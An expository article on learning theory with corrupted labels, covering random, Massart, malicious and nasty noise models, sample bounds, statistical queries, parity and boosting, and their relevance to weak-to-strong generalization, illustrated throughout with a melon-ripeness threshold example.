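# Learning from Corrupted Labels: What Random, Massart, Malicious and Nasty Noise Imply for a Student Trained by a Weaker Supervisor

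## What does it mean for a student to beat the labeler that trained it?

In supervised learning, a computer infers a rule from examples paired with answers, called labels, such as "cat" for a photograph or "spam" for an email. Some labels are wrong because annotators misread, instructions are ambiguous, sensors fail, or, occasionally, someone falsifies data on purpose. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what an algorithm can infer from how much data, has covered wrong labels since the 1980s under the name of label noise. Researchers usually ask how accurate an algorithm can become when a certain share of its training labels is wrong. We can also ask whether the student, the algorithm that trains on the labels, can become more accurate than the labeler, or supervisor, that supplied them.

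The question needs some care to state, because there are two things to measure a student's accuracy against: the truth, and the labels.

### Learning when every label is correct

Most of the theory builds on probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a model that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. For example, suppose a packing house takes a sugar reading between 0 and 100 from every melon, and a melon is ripe if its reading is 60 or higher. The student isn't told this threshold. It receives a batch of readings, each labeled "ripe" or "unripe", and has to produce a rule for classifying melons outside the batch.

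The readings are the inputs. How often each reading turns up is the distribution; suppose that all readings are equally common, so that any ten-point stretch of the scale holds 10% of the melons. The true rule, "ripe from 60 upward", is the target. The concept class is the set of rules that the target might be, in this case every rule of the form "ripe from t upward". The student may rely on the class but not on any particular t. The rule that it outputs is its hypothesis, h. If c is the target and x a random input from the distribution, then

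true error of h = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)].

No finite batch determines t exactly, and an unlucky batch may be badly unrepresentative. The PAC criterion allows for both by requiring that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the hypothesis has true error at most ε. Take ε = 5% and δ = 1%, and let the student use the lowest reading labeled "ripe" as its threshold. With correct labels, this hypothesis errs only on melons between 60 and that reading, so its true error exceeds 5% only if the batch contains no melon between 60 and 65. A random melon falls outside that range with probability 0.95, and all n independent melons do so with probability 0.95ⁿ. This drops below 1% at n = 90, so 90 melons are enough.

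The calculation also works when some readings are more common than others. For another distribution, the stretch from 60 to 65 becomes whatever stretch above the mark holds 5% of the melons, and ninety melons are still enough. A guarantee that holds for every distribution is called distribution-independent. In fixed-distribution learning, the student only has to succeed on one distribution, which its designer knows in advance and can exploit. For instance, a designer who knows how many melons normally read between 60 and 70 has reason to suspect a batch with twice that number.

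Richer concept classes need more examples. The standard measure of richness is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have d = 1, because they can label a single melon ripe or unripe, but no threshold labels the less sweet of two melons ripe and the sweeter one unripe. Rules of the form "ripe between s and t" have d = 2, because they can label two melons in all four ways, but they can't label the least sweet and sweetest of three melons ripe and the middle one unripe.

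A single wrong label can mislead a method that picks the lowest "ripe" reading. Suppose the batch has readings of 40, 50, 55, 58 and 70, and the labeler has wrongly marked the 50 as ripe. Because of that one label, the method returns a threshold of 50, which has a true error of 10%. *Learning in the Presence of Noise*, a chapter in Kearns and Vazirani's 1994 textbook on computational learning theory, makes the same criticism of algorithms that irreversibly revise their hypothesis because of a single example. It recommends drawing conclusions from the statistics of large samples instead.

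Empirical risk minimization (ERM) returns the hypothesis in the class that disagrees with the fewest training labels. In the batch of five, any threshold above 58 and up to 70 disagrees with one label (the wrong one), and every other threshold disagrees with at least two, so ERM picks a threshold near the true one. The search is easy for thresholds, because an algorithm can sort the readings and try every gap. For some other classes, the search may take too long for any computer. Learning theory therefore distinguishes between what can be learned from the data and what an efficient algorithm can learn, where "efficient" means that the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

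A hypothesis can also be deterministic or randomized. A deterministic hypothesis always gives the same input the same label, while a randomized one may choose the label by tossing a weighted coin. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) represents a randomized hypothesis by a number g(x) between −1 and 1 for every input x, and the hypothesis answers "ripe" with probability (1 + g(x))/2. A value of 0 is a fair coin, and the true error includes the coin's mistakes. The difference shows up at a heavy point, a single input with substantial probability of its own. Suppose that a fifth of all melons read exactly 60, and that the student cannot tell from the labels whether 60 counts as ripe. A deterministic hypothesis is wrong on either none or all of those melons, so they add either 0 or 20 percentage points to its true error. A fair coin at 60 adds 10 points in either case. Blanc argues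 for randomized hypotheses on the grounds that noisy data are inherently uncertain, much like the weather, where a forecast of a 30% chance of rain is more useful than a flat "dry".

### Error against the truth and error against the labels

Suppose a strict grader supplies the labels. It calls melons ripe only at 70 or above, so it mislabels everything between 60 and 70 and has a true error of 10%. We can now compare some thresholds that a student might return.

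A student that learns a threshold of 70 agrees with every label the grader gives, so it has the same true error as the grader, 10%. Thresholds of 60 and 80 each disagree with 10% of the labels, but the true error is zero at 60 and 20% at 80. A 10% disagreement rate therefore doesn't show whether the student is better or worse than its labeler.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) distinguishes risk, the probability of disagreeing with the target, from disagreement rate, the probability of disagreeing with labels that may be wrong. Risk is the true error. Without access to the truth, we can measure only the disagreement rate, even on a held-out test set if the same grader labeled it. The threshold of 70 scores best on such a test. OPT is the disagreement rate of the target itself, which equals the average rate of wrong labels and is 10% here. The risk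 of any hypothesis differs from its disagreement rate by at most OPT, in either direction. This bound is informative when OPT is tiny, but not much help when the student is trying to get its risk below OPT.

Blanc points out that, for the same noise model, some authors measure error against the target and others against the noisy labels, and that the best achievable guarantee depends on which definition they use. The classical noise models mostly use the more demanding definition, in which the student must agree with the target even though its training labels may be wrong.

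To beat the labeler is to have lower true error than the labeler has. With only two possible labels, the definition has a useful consequence. Wherever student and labeler disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let a be the probability that the student departs from the labeler and is right, and b the probability that it departs and is wrong. Then

student's true error = labeler's true error − a + b,

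and the student wins exactly when a is larger than b. A student that copies every label has a = b = 0 and ties. A threshold of 57 departs from the strict grader on 13% of melons: it corrects all of the grader's mistakes between 60 and 70, adds new ones between 57 and 60, and finishes with a true error of 3%. A threshold of 45 corrects the same mistakes but adds 15 points of its own, and loses.

Beating the labeler is a claim about average accuracy. The student with the threshold of 57 beats the strict grader but still gets some melons wrong that the grader got right. A student can also beat the labeler without recovering the target or matching what it would have achieved with correct labels.

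### The modern version: a strong student and a weak supervisor

The comparison became more important with large language models. In the OpenAI paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues worry that people will one day have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot reliably check. To simulate that situation, they used a small model to supervise a much more capable one. Both had been pretrained on a large general body of text. They fine-tuned the small model, which means they trained it further on one task, using correct labels. They then had it label new examples and fine-tuned the large model on those labels alone. They also fine-tuned the same large model on correct labels to estimate the best accuracy it could reach. The large students were generally more accurate than their supervisors, even though the training rewarded them for matching the supervisors'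 labels, mistakes included. The hope is that pretraining has already given the large model a good grasp of the task, so the weak labels only need to indicate which task to perform. Later theoretical work studies when this should work. For example, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error.

Burns and colleagues also give a reason to expect no improvement over the supervisor. With infinite training data, they write, simply fitting the weak labels should produce perfect imitation, which would leave the student only as accurate as its supervisor. This argument assumes that the student can reproduce the supervisor's errors. In the melon example, a student that searches through thresholds can exactly copy the strict grader's rule, "ripe from 70 upward". A careless grader who applies the correct mark of 60 but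 writes down the wrong word for one melon in ten, at random, has the same 10% true error, but no threshold reproduces those mistakes.

### How labels go wrong

A noise model specifies how labels become wrong. The table sorts the main models by who decides which examples are corrupted, whether the inputs can change as well as the labels, and whether the wrong label is random or chosen. The noise rate η is the fraction of corrupted examples, except under Massart noise, where it is an upper bound on the flip probability at any input.

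| Noise model | Who decides which examples are wrong? | Can inputs change? | Is the wrong label random or chosen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | A coin with the same probability η, below 1/2, for every example | No | Random: the coin alone flips the label |
| Massart noise | A coin whose probability η(x) varies with the input but never exceeds η, below 1/2 | No | Random: the coin alone flips the label |
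| Malicious classification noise | A coin with probability η, below 1/2, gives the adversary an opening; the adversary may decline it | No | Chosen |
| Agnostic noise | An adversary, who fixes a labeling function in advance that differs from the target with probability at most η | No | Chosen in advance; the function may itself be random |
| Nasty classification noise | An adversary, after seeing the whole clean sample | No | Chosen |
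| Malicious noise | A coin with probability η | Yes | Chosen, together with the input |
| Nasty noise | An adversary, after seeing the whole clean sample | Yes | Chosen, together with the input |

The adversary represents the worst case, so a guarantee that holds against an adversary also holds for a well-meaning labeler whose errors happen to fall in the most damaging places. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broadly distinguishes adversarial models from benign ones, in which the noise affects all examples alike. Random classification noise, which Angluin and Laird introduced in 1988, is the standard benign model, and the careless grader is an example of it. The noise rate must stay below 1/2 because at 1/2 every label is a fair coin toss and carries no information about the target.

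Massart noise allows some inputs to be harder to label than others, which Diochnos motivates with human experts who find certain cases hard to judge. For example, a hesitant grader might mislabel a melon with probability 40% when its reading is between 55 and 65, and never otherwise. The bound η is then 40%, but the average rate of wrong labels, OPT, is only 4%, because a tenth of the melons fall in that range. η and OPT are equal under random classification noise but can be far apart under Massart noise, where a guarantee in terms of one implies little about the other.

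The strict grader fits neither description because it mislabels every input between 60 and 70. Its labels have agnostic noise, meaning they follow a fixed rule that differs from the target on 10% of inputs.

The difference between the adversarial models is easiest to see in a batch of 1,000 melons with η = 10%. About 100 melons have readings between 60 and 70. An adversary wants to make the threshold look like 70.

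- Under malicious classification noise the coin comes up for about 100 melons, scattered over the whole scale. Only about ten of them read between 60 and 70, and the adversary can falsify those ten labels.
- Under nasty classification noise the adversary looks over the whole batch and spends all 100 or so corruptions between 60 and 70. The result is what the strict grader would have written.
- Under malicious noise the coin again picks about 100 scattered melons, but the adversary can swap each of them for an invented melon with a reading of 65 and the label "unripe". Some 90 honest melons remain between 60 and 70, now facing 100 forgeries.
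- Under nasty noise the adversary can remove the honest melons from that stretch and put forgeries in their place, so that hardly any truthful evidence about it survives.

Blanc and colleagues define the malicious and nasty models so that the number of corrupted examples in each follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability η. Unlike the malicious adversary, the nasty adversary can choose which examples to corrupt. The malicious adversary, as usually defined, must also work through the batch in order without seeing later examples.

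Malicious classification noise and malicious noise are different models, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions about what a student can achieve. In malicious classification noise, every input is genuine, and with probability η the adversary gets to choose whether to flip the label. In malicious noise, the adversary controls the entire example with probability η. Diochnos remarks that the first name is odd. At equal η, malicious classification noise produces on average no more wrong labels than random classification noise, because the adversary can only decline flips that the random process would have made. Terminology also varies for nasty noise, which Diochnos classes as data poisoning, reasoning that an adversary who picks the targets is no longer part of the process that generates the data.

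In the label-only models, the student beats the labeler if its true error is lower than the labeler's error rate, as with the strict grader. This comparison is a little artificial when the adversary can also change inputs, because an adversary who invents melons has no error rate on real ones. The natural test there is whether the student's true error can fall below η, the fraction of the data that the adversary controls.

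A weak supervisor fits the noise models that corrupt only labels. If it always returns the same label for the same input, it is a fixed function that differs from the target at some rate, which is agnostic noise by definition. This description gives the rate of the mistakes but not where they fall. Burns and colleagues expect the location to matter, since they call their weak models' errors "instance-dependent" and much harder to address than uniform label noise.

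## Why can a student recover the truth from labels flipped at random?

The careless grader mislabels one melon in ten at random, yet a student trained on these labels can become far more accurate than the grader. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) proved this for random classification noise in general, and the student in the proof only has to run ERM.

### Random flips keep the hypotheses in order

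Let e be the true error of a hypothesis. There are two ways for it to disagree with a noisy label. Either the hypothesis is wrong and the label is right, which has probability e(1 − η), or the hypothesis is right and the coin has flipped the label, which has probability (1 − e)η. We may multiply the probabilities because the coin ignores the input. Adding the two cases gives

disagreement = e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + (1 − 2η)e.

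The target has e = 0, so it disagrees with a fraction η of the labels. Every other hypothesis disagrees with more of them, and the excess is proportional to its true error. A threshold of 60 disagrees with 10% of the careless grader's labels, a threshold of 70 with 18%, and a threshold of 80 with 26%. Ranking the thresholds by disagreement therefore gives the same order as ranking them by true error. With the strict grader's labels, 70 came first and 60 tied with 80.

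Since 1 − 2η is positive for every η below 1/2, noise at any such rate doesn't change the order of the hypotheses by error. Diochnos points out that this also holds when the target lies outside the class. ERM then tends toward the hypothesis in the class closest to the target.

Noise shrinks the gaps between hypotheses. A difference of 10 percentage points in true error becomes a difference of 8 points in disagreement with the noisy labels at η = 10%, 4 points at 30%, and 0.2 points at 49%. A student can make up for this with a larger sample, because sampling error shrinks as the sample grows. More labels therefore move the student toward the target if they come from the careless grader, but toward 70 if they come from the strict one. The identity would fail if the coin's weight varied from input to input, because the multiplication above would no longer be valid.

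### How many labels are enough?

To get a larger class than thresholds, suppose the packing house replaces the sugar reading with 20 yes-or-no checks: is the melon firm, is it heavy for its size, does the stem slip off, and so on. A rule is a list of checks, and it classifies a melon as ripe if the melon passes every check on the list. There are 2²⁰ such lists, a little over a million, and one of them is the target. Angluin and Laird showed that for a finite class H,

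m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

labels are enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, any hypothesis that minimizes disagreements on m labels then has true error below ε. If η is unknown, the student can put an upper bound on it into the formula.

With η = 30% and ε = δ = 5%, the logarithm is about 17.55 and the denominator is 0.0025 × 0.16 = 0.0004, so m is about 88,000. The proof compares the target with the bad hypotheses, those with a true error of at least 5%. By the identity, the target has an expected disagreement of 30%, and every bad hypothesis has at least 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 32%. If every disagreement rate on the sample is within one percentage point of its expected value, no bad hypothesis can have a lower rate than the target. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, implies that the probability of a larger deviation for any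 one hypothesis is at most 2exp(−2m × 0.01²), or about one in 21 million at m = 88,000. With about a million hypotheses, the probability that any of them deviates that far is at most 5%.

The student now errs on at most 5% of melons, while its labeler erred on 30%. By the previous section's accounting, a student with a true error of exactly 5% correctly disagrees with the labeler on 0.3 × 0.95 = 28.5% of melons and wrongly disagrees on 0.7 × 0.05 = 3.5%, which gives 30 − 28.5 + 3.5 = 5%. Enough labels can bring the true error below any positive level. By the same formula, about 2.2 million labels bring it below 1%.

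The number of labels required grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses in the class, so doubling the class adds about 3,500 labels. But a class that contains every possible labeling of N inputs has 2^N members, so the bound requires several labels per input. A student with such a class and only one label per input can reproduce every label it receives, including the flipped ones, and is then no more accurate than the labeler.

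Most of the 88,000 labels are an artefact of the proof, which estimates every disagreement rate over all melons. To compare the target with a rival, we only need the melons that they classify differently. On the rest, a flipped label counts equally against both. Suppose the rival has a true error of 5%. In a sample of 4,200 melons, it differs from the target on about 210, and it can match the target's score only if the coin has flipped at least half of those labels. We would expect 63 flips, and 105 is very unlikely. A standard tail bound on this comparison shows that

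m ≥ 2 ln(|H|/δ) / (ε(1 − 2η)²)

labels are enough, which is about 4,200 in the example. The saving comes from having ε in the denominator instead of ε². Angluin and Laird already mention that Laird had found a bound of this kind.

| Noise rate η | Factor 1/(1 − 2η)² | Labels by the 1988 bound | Labels by the sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 22,000 | 1,100 |
| 30% | 6.25 | 88,000 | 4,200 |
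| 40% | 25 | 351,000 | 17,000 |
| 45% | 100 | 1.4 million | 67,000 |
| 49% | 2,500 | 35 million | 1.7 million |

(All rows use 2²⁰ hypotheses and ε = δ = 5%. With correct labels, 338 are enough.)

For infinite classes, the VC dimension d replaces the logarithm, and the student needs on the order of d/(ε(1 − 2η)²) labels, up to logarithmic factors. This rate is close to the best possible. Hans Ulrich Simon proved a lower bound of the same form, and Javed Aslam and Scott Decatur added a confidence term to it, log(1/δ)/(ε(1 − 2η)²).

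The lower bound is easiest to understand with about d rare inputs, of total probability on the order of ε, and a class that can label them in every possible way. The label of one input then carries no information about the others, so the student must learn each from its own noisy labels. When each noisy label is wrong with probability η, this takes on the order of 1/(1 − 2η)² labels per input. Each input appears in only about a fraction ε/d of the examples, so the student needs on the order of d/(ε(1 − 2η)²) examples in total.

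### Estimating the noise rate

ERM doesn't use η. The student needs η only to decide how many labels to collect, and an upper bound below 1/2 is enough. The student can get such a bound from the noisy labels, because the target disagrees with them at rate η and no hypothesis in the class has a lower rate.

Angluin and Laird's procedure tries the guesses 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, halving the distance to 1/2 each time. In every round it draws a fresh sample, finds the lowest disagreement in the class, and stops if this is below the guess by a safety margin. The margin is 1/8 in the first round and halves in every later one. Suppose η is 30% and the samples are accurate to within the margin. The guess of 25% fails because the lowest disagreement can't be below 12.5%. The guess of 37.5% passes if the lowest disagreement is below 31.25%, which may or may not happen. The guess of 43.75% is certain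 to pass, since its threshold is 40.6%. For the class of 2²⁰ lists, the three rounds use about 13,000 labels. Diochnos adds a guarantee that the resulting bound on η is at least a quarter as far from 1/2 as η is.

The procedure relies on the flips being random and the target being in the class. If we ran it on the strict grader's labels, it would find a threshold that agrees with every label, and we couldn't tell from the data that a tenth of the labels are wrong.

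### Finding the best hypothesis can take too long

The sample bounds don't account for running time. A student can easily count disagreements for a million lists, but 1,000 checks would give 2¹⁰⁰⁰ lists, which is too many to try one by one, so the student would need a faster method.

Angluin and Laird proved that minimizing disagreements is NP-hard for these lists, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it on every sample unless P = NP. Their proof starts from a well-known hard problem about graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of the pairs. The problem is to choose the fewest points that include at least one end of every line.

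The translation from graphs to melons gives each of a graph's n points its own check. For each point, it adds one melon that fails only that check and is labeled ripe. For each line, it adds n + 1 identical melons that fail exactly the two checks at the line's ends and are labeled unripe. A list with neither of a line's two checks gets all n + 1 of that line's melons wrong. A list of every check gets only n melons wrong, so the best list must include at least one of the two checks for every line. Each check on the list adds one disagreement, because the melon that fails only that check is labeled ripe. The list with the fewest disagreements therefore solves the graph problem.

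The proof needs carefully arranged labels and only rules out one method. Angluin and Laird use a different one, which tests the checks one at a time. If a check is on the target list, every melon that fails it is unripe and can be labeled ripe only by a flip. At η = 30%, the share of these melons labeled ripe is therefore 30%. If a check isn't on the list and half of the melons that fail it are ripe, the share labeled ripe is 30% + 0.4 × 50% = 50%. The algorithm keeps the checks whose share is close to η and drops those whose share is clearly higher. Checks that almost no melon fails hardly affect the error, whether they are kept or dropped. With a thousand checks, the algorithm needs a thousand tallies instead of a search through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ lists. The resulting list may not have the fewest disagreements, but with high probability its true error is below ε. Angluin and Laird prove this for a broader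 class, in which each item on the list may combine up to k checks with "or".

### Learning from statistics instead of single examples

The tallies work because they depend on many examples at once. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, turned this observation into a general method. In his statistical query model, the algorithm submits queries instead of seeing examples. Each query consists of a tolerance τ and a yes-or-no property χ of an input and its label. The algorithm receives an estimate, accurate to within τ, of the probability that a correctly labeled random example has the property. An efficient algorithm may make only polynomially many queries, each easy to evaluate and with a tolerance that isn't too small. Kearns proved that any class efficiently learnable in this way is also efficiently learnable under random classification noise at any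 rate below 1/2.

His proof had to show how to answer a query about correct labels using only noisy ones. In the sugar-reading example, with a target of 60 and η = 30%, the packing house might ship every melon that reads 80 or more without looking at the label, ship melons between 50 and 80 only if they are ripe, and ship nothing below 50. The query is what share of melons it should ship. The true answer is 40%, which is every melon that reads 60 or more.

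1. Separate the inputs for which the label affects the answer from the inputs for which it doesn't. The label matters only between 50 and 80. This stretch holds p = 30% of the melons, which the algorithm can measure without trusting any label.
2. Among the other inputs, measure the share of all melons that have the property. This is q = 20%, the melons at 80 or above, and again it doesn't depend on any label.
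3. Measure how often the property holds with the noisy labels. The ripe melons between 60 and 80 contribute 20% × 0.7 = 14%, and the mislabeled ones between 50 and 60 contribute 10% × 0.3 = 3%. With the 20% from step 2, the noisy answer is 37%.
4. Undo the flips where the label matters, then add q back:

true answer = (noisy answer − q − ηp)/(1 − 2η) + q = (0.37 − 0.20 − 0.09)/0.4 + 0.20 = 0.40.

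If the label matters for every input, then p = 1 and q = 0, and the formula becomes the disagreement identity solved for the true error.

Dividing by 0.4 multiplies the sampling errors by 2.5, so the student needs about six times as many labels for the same accuracy. The correction also requires a good estimate of η. To get around this, Kearns runs the whole algorithm once for each of a series of closely spaced guesses at η. One guess must be close to the true value, so one of the resulting hypotheses must be accurate. The identity lets the student find it by choosing the hypothesis that agrees best with a fresh batch of noisy labels.

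Many algorithms that a single wrong label would ruin can be rewritten to use statistical queries. For example, the usual way to learn a rectangle is to take the smallest one that contains all the positive examples. This fails for the same reason as taking the lowest "ripe" reading. Kearns instead cuts each axis into short intervals, estimates the share of positive examples in each, and puts the edge of the rectangle where that share first rises clearly above zero. He found that practically every class known to be efficiently learnable with correct labels could also be learned with statistical queries.

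Another example is the class of halfspaces, which classify an input by whether a weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold. Kearns gives a short algorithm for the case where the threshold is zero and the inputs are spread evenly in all directions around the origin. In that case, the true error of a guess is proportional to the angle between its weights and the correct ones, so estimating the errors of a few guesses is enough to locate the correct weights. Avrim Blum, Alan Frieze, Ravi Kannan and Santosh Vempala later gave an efficient algorithm that works for any distribution of inputs and begins by removing outliers.

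The method also tolerates noise that comes in bursts. Kearns lets an adversary decide in advance how likely the label at each position in the sequence is to be wrong, up to 100%, as long as the average stays at or below a rate η under 1/2. For example, a grader could get every label wrong for an hour. The student only has to shuffle the examples before training, because the adversary chose the bad positions without knowing which melons would fill them.

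### Parity: enough information, no known fast algorithm

Kearns found one notable exception, a class of functions called parities. Each parity is defined by a hidden subset of the positions in a string of n bits. The label is 1 if the number of ones in those positions is odd, and 0 if it is even. Parities are easy to learn from correct labels, because each example is a linear equation modulo 2 and a computer can solve the system by elimination. But elimination gives a useless answer when some of the equations are wrong, and with n = 100 and η = 30%, the probability that 100 equations are all correct is about 3 in 10¹⁶.

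Statistical queries don't help the student to learn a parity. Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a guess that is wrong about one position has the same 50% true error as a guess that is wrong about all of them, and the student can't tell whether it is getting closer. Kearns showed that the answer to any query is almost the same for nearly every parity. The answer's variance over a random choice of the hidden subset is at most 2^−(n+2), so its standard deviation for 100 bits is at most 2⁻⁵¹. Replying with the average answer is therefore within tolerance for almost every parity and eliminates almost none of them. An algorithm would need exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance. The proof uses no unproven assumption about computation.

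Yet the noisy labels contain enough information to identify the correct subset, because by the identity it disagrees with 30% of them and every other subset disagrees with 50%. For uniformly random strings of 100 bits, about 1,800 labels are enough to identify it with 95% probability, by the sharper sample bound, but an exhaustive search would have to go through 2¹⁰⁰ subsets.

Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found the best-known improvement on trying every subset. Adding two examples bit by bit modulo 2, and adding their labels the same way, gives another example of the same parity. Their algorithm collects a huge number of examples, sorts them by their first block of bits, and adds pairs that agree on that block, which turns the block to zeros. Once it has cleared all but one position this way, the label indicates whether the remaining position belongs to the subset.

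Every addition makes the labels noisier. If each label has a 30% chance of being wrong, the sum of two is wrong 42% of the time, and the sum of four is wrong 48.7% of the time. The algorithm can therefore run only a few rounds, so it has to use large blocks, and finding pairs that agree on a large block takes exponentially many examples. The best compromise gives a running time of 2^O(n/log n), slightly better than exponential. For parities that involve only about the first log n · log log n bits, the method runs in polynomial time, although statistical queries still can't learn them efficiently. This answered a question Kearns had left open by showing that efficient learning with random noise doesn't always reduce to statistical queries.

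Finding an efficient algorithm for unrestricted parities remains a central open problem. Diochnos reports that researchers widely believe the problem is hard, and that several cryptographic constructions depend on that hardness. If they are right, then for some classes a student has enough information to beat a labeler that errs at random but cannot feasibly use it.

### Boosting gets stuck at the labeler's error rate

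Boosting builds an accurate hypothesis out of poor ones. It starts from a weak learner, an algorithm whose hypotheses do slightly better than chance, with true error at most 1/2 − γ on any distribution for some small γ. The booster runs the weak learner many times on differently weighted versions of the data and combines the results. With correct labels, it can reach any accuracy. Kalai and Servedio (2005), in *Boosting in the presence of noise*, asked how accurate a booster can be under random classification noise.

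Part of the problem is that a weak learner can meet its requirement without being useful. If 80% of melons are unripe, a learner that always answers "unripe" has a true error of only 20%. To get a more useful rule, the booster has to give the learner a distribution in which ripe and unripe melons are about equally common. With correct labels, the booster can do this easily by discarding some of the unripe melons.

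Now suppose that 29% of melons are ripe and the labels have a noise rate of 30%. Of all melons, 20.3% are ripe and labeled ripe, and 21.3% are unripe but labeled ripe, so fewer than half of the melons labeled ripe are truly ripe. The booster therefore can't assemble a large and varied sample in which half the melons are ripe, no matter how it selects them by label. The weak learner may keep answering "unripe", with a true error of 29%.

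Kalai and Servedio used this to prove that, if one-way functions exist, no efficient black-box booster can guarantee a true error any fixed margin below the noise rate. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography assumes they exist. A black-box booster can run the weak learner but not inspect its code, which was true of all the boosting algorithms known at the time.

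In the proof, the target is a function that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a random one, so the booster can't learn it without the weak learner. The weak learner has the target built in, but outputs it only when its sample contains enough different positive examples. Otherwise it returns a table that the booster could have compiled itself, which gives the majority label for each input that came up repeatedly and a constant answer for everything else.

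Some assumption about computation is unavoidable here, as a booster with exponential time could simply try every guess about which labels are wrong.

The limit is exact, because Kalai and Servedio also give a booster that gets arbitrarily close to the noise rate. It builds a flow chart out of the weak learner's hypotheses and splits a box by running the weak learner on a balanced sample from that box. It balances the sample by discarding some examples and flipping some labels, so that both classes are equally common and equally noisy. This works only while the rarer class makes up more than a fraction η of the box. Otherwise, the algorithm doesn't split the box, leaving an error of about η there. If the labeler errs on 30% of inputs, an efficient black-box booster is guaranteed an error of about 30%, the same as the labeler's. ERM on the same kind of labels achieves a much lower error when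 the hypothesis class is small enough and the search is feasible.

A stronger requirement on the weak learner removes the barrier. Kalai and Servedio define an "okay learner" as one whose hypotheses have an error of at most 1/2 − γ after the two classes are reweighted to be equally common. A hypothesis that always gives the same answer has an error of exactly 1/2 after this reweighting, so it no longer qualifies. The okay-learner condition is equivalent to requiring that the covariance between the hypothesis and the target be at least some positive amount that depends on γ.

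The usual definition of a weak learner can even admit hypotheses that have negative covariance with the target. Suppose a melon is ripe exactly when it passes three independent checks, and half of all melons pass each one. The rule "ripe if it fails all three" has a true error of only 25%, but its covariance with the target is negative. With an okay learner, the booster no longer has to construct a balanced sample from noisy labels, and Kalai and Servedio prove that it can reach any accuracy at any noise rate below 1/2. Any weak learner can be converted into an okay learner when labels are correct, but with noisy labels only the reverse conversion is guaranteed.

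## What can a student learn from a labeler that is right more often than not on every input?

Random classification noise flips every label with the same probability, so annotators would mistake a sharp photograph of a cat for a dog as often as a blurred one. Real labelers find some inputs harder than others. Sloan (1989), in *Computational Learning Theory*, thought it intuitive that labelers would get "borderline" inputs wrong much more often than "obvious" ones. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, give blurry images and ambiguous text as examples of harder inputs.

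Under Massart noise, the flip probability η(x) can vary with the input x but never exceeds a bound η below 1/2. The labeler is therefore right more often than not on every input. If we could ask it about the same melon many times, the majority of its answers would be right, but the student usually gets only one answer per melon and doesn't know η(x).

Suppose a reluctant grader errs only on the same melons as the strict grader, those between 60 and 70, but mislabels each with a probability of just 40%. As with the hesitant grader, η is 40% and OPT is 4%.

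### The target still has the fewest disagreements

We can compare a hypothesis h with the target c one input at a time. Where they agree, they disagree with the label equally often. Where they differ, the target disagrees with the label with probability η(x) and h does so with probability 1 − η(x), so h does worse by 1 − 2η(x). Averaging over all inputs gives

disagreement of h − OPT = average of (1 − 2η(x)) · [h(x) ≠ c(x)],

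where the bracket equals 1 if h and c differ at x, and 0 otherwise. The left-hand side is the excess disagreement of h. Since 1 − 2η(x) is never smaller than 1 − 2η,

true error of h ≤ excess disagreement of h / (1 − 2η).

The two sides are equal under random classification noise. Under Massart noise, the true error is at most the right-hand side, so a hypothesis with almost no excess disagreement must be close to the target.

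| Threshold | True error | Disagreement with the reluctant grader | Disagreement with the strict grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 5% | 9% | 15% |
| 60 (target) | 0% | 4% | 10% |
| 65 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 70 | 10% | 6% | 0% |
| 80 | 20% | 16% | 10% |

With the reluctant grader's labels, the target again ranks first, but the other thresholds are not in order of true error. The threshold of 70 has twice the true error of the threshold of 55, yet it disagrees with fewer labels, because a wrong answer between 60 and 70 adds only a fifth as much disagreement as one elsewhere.

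The order matters if the student's class doesn't contain the target. A student choosing only between 55 and 70 would pick 70, the worse of the two, no matter how many labels it had. Unlike with random flips, we can count on ERM to find the best hypothesis in the class only if the class contains the target.

If the labeler's probability of error is at most η < 1/2 on every input, the proof by Angluin and Laird still works, because any hypothesis with a true error of at least ε has a rate of disagreement with the labels at least (1 − 2η)ε higher than that of the correct hypothesis. With enough labels, the student can bring its true error arbitrarily close to zero, although efficient algorithms for Massart noise face a separate barrier.

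### An adversary who can only decline to flip

Sloan came to essentially the same model by asking how powerful an adversary could be if a student must still be able to learn at any noise rate below 1/2. In his model, called malicious classification noise, the adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the target fully. For each example, a coin comes up heads with probability η, and only then can the adversary choose whether to flip the label.

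*Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2021) describes the two models as equivalent. To flip the label of x with probability η(x), the adversary accepts an opportunity to flip it with probability η(x)/η. With η = 40%, for example, it can flip a melon's label 10% of the time by accepting one opportunity in four. It can imitate the reluctant grader by accepting every opportunity between 60 and 70 and none elsewhere. Conversely, an adversary that looks only at the current input flips each label with probability at most η, which is Massart noise. Diochnos still distinguishes the models because the malicious adversary may also consider earlier examples, in which case the labels are no longer independent.

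Sloan proved that ERM needs no more labels in this model than under random flips at the same η. His proof is a coupling argument, which means that it builds both kinds of noisy sample from the same coin tosses:

1. Draw a batch and flip every label for which the coin comes up. This batch has random classification noise.
2. Restore the labels that the adversary would have declined to flip. This batch has malicious classification noise.

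Restoring a melon's flipped label never reduces the target's lead over a rival hypothesis, where the lead is how many fewer labels the target disagrees with. The target disagreed with the flipped label and agrees with the restored one, so it has one fewer disagreement. If the rival classifies the melon the same way, it also has one fewer, and the lead stays the same. If the rival classifies the melon differently, it gains a disagreement, and the lead grows by two. So if the target has fewer disagreements than every bad hypothesis on the first batch, it also does on the second.

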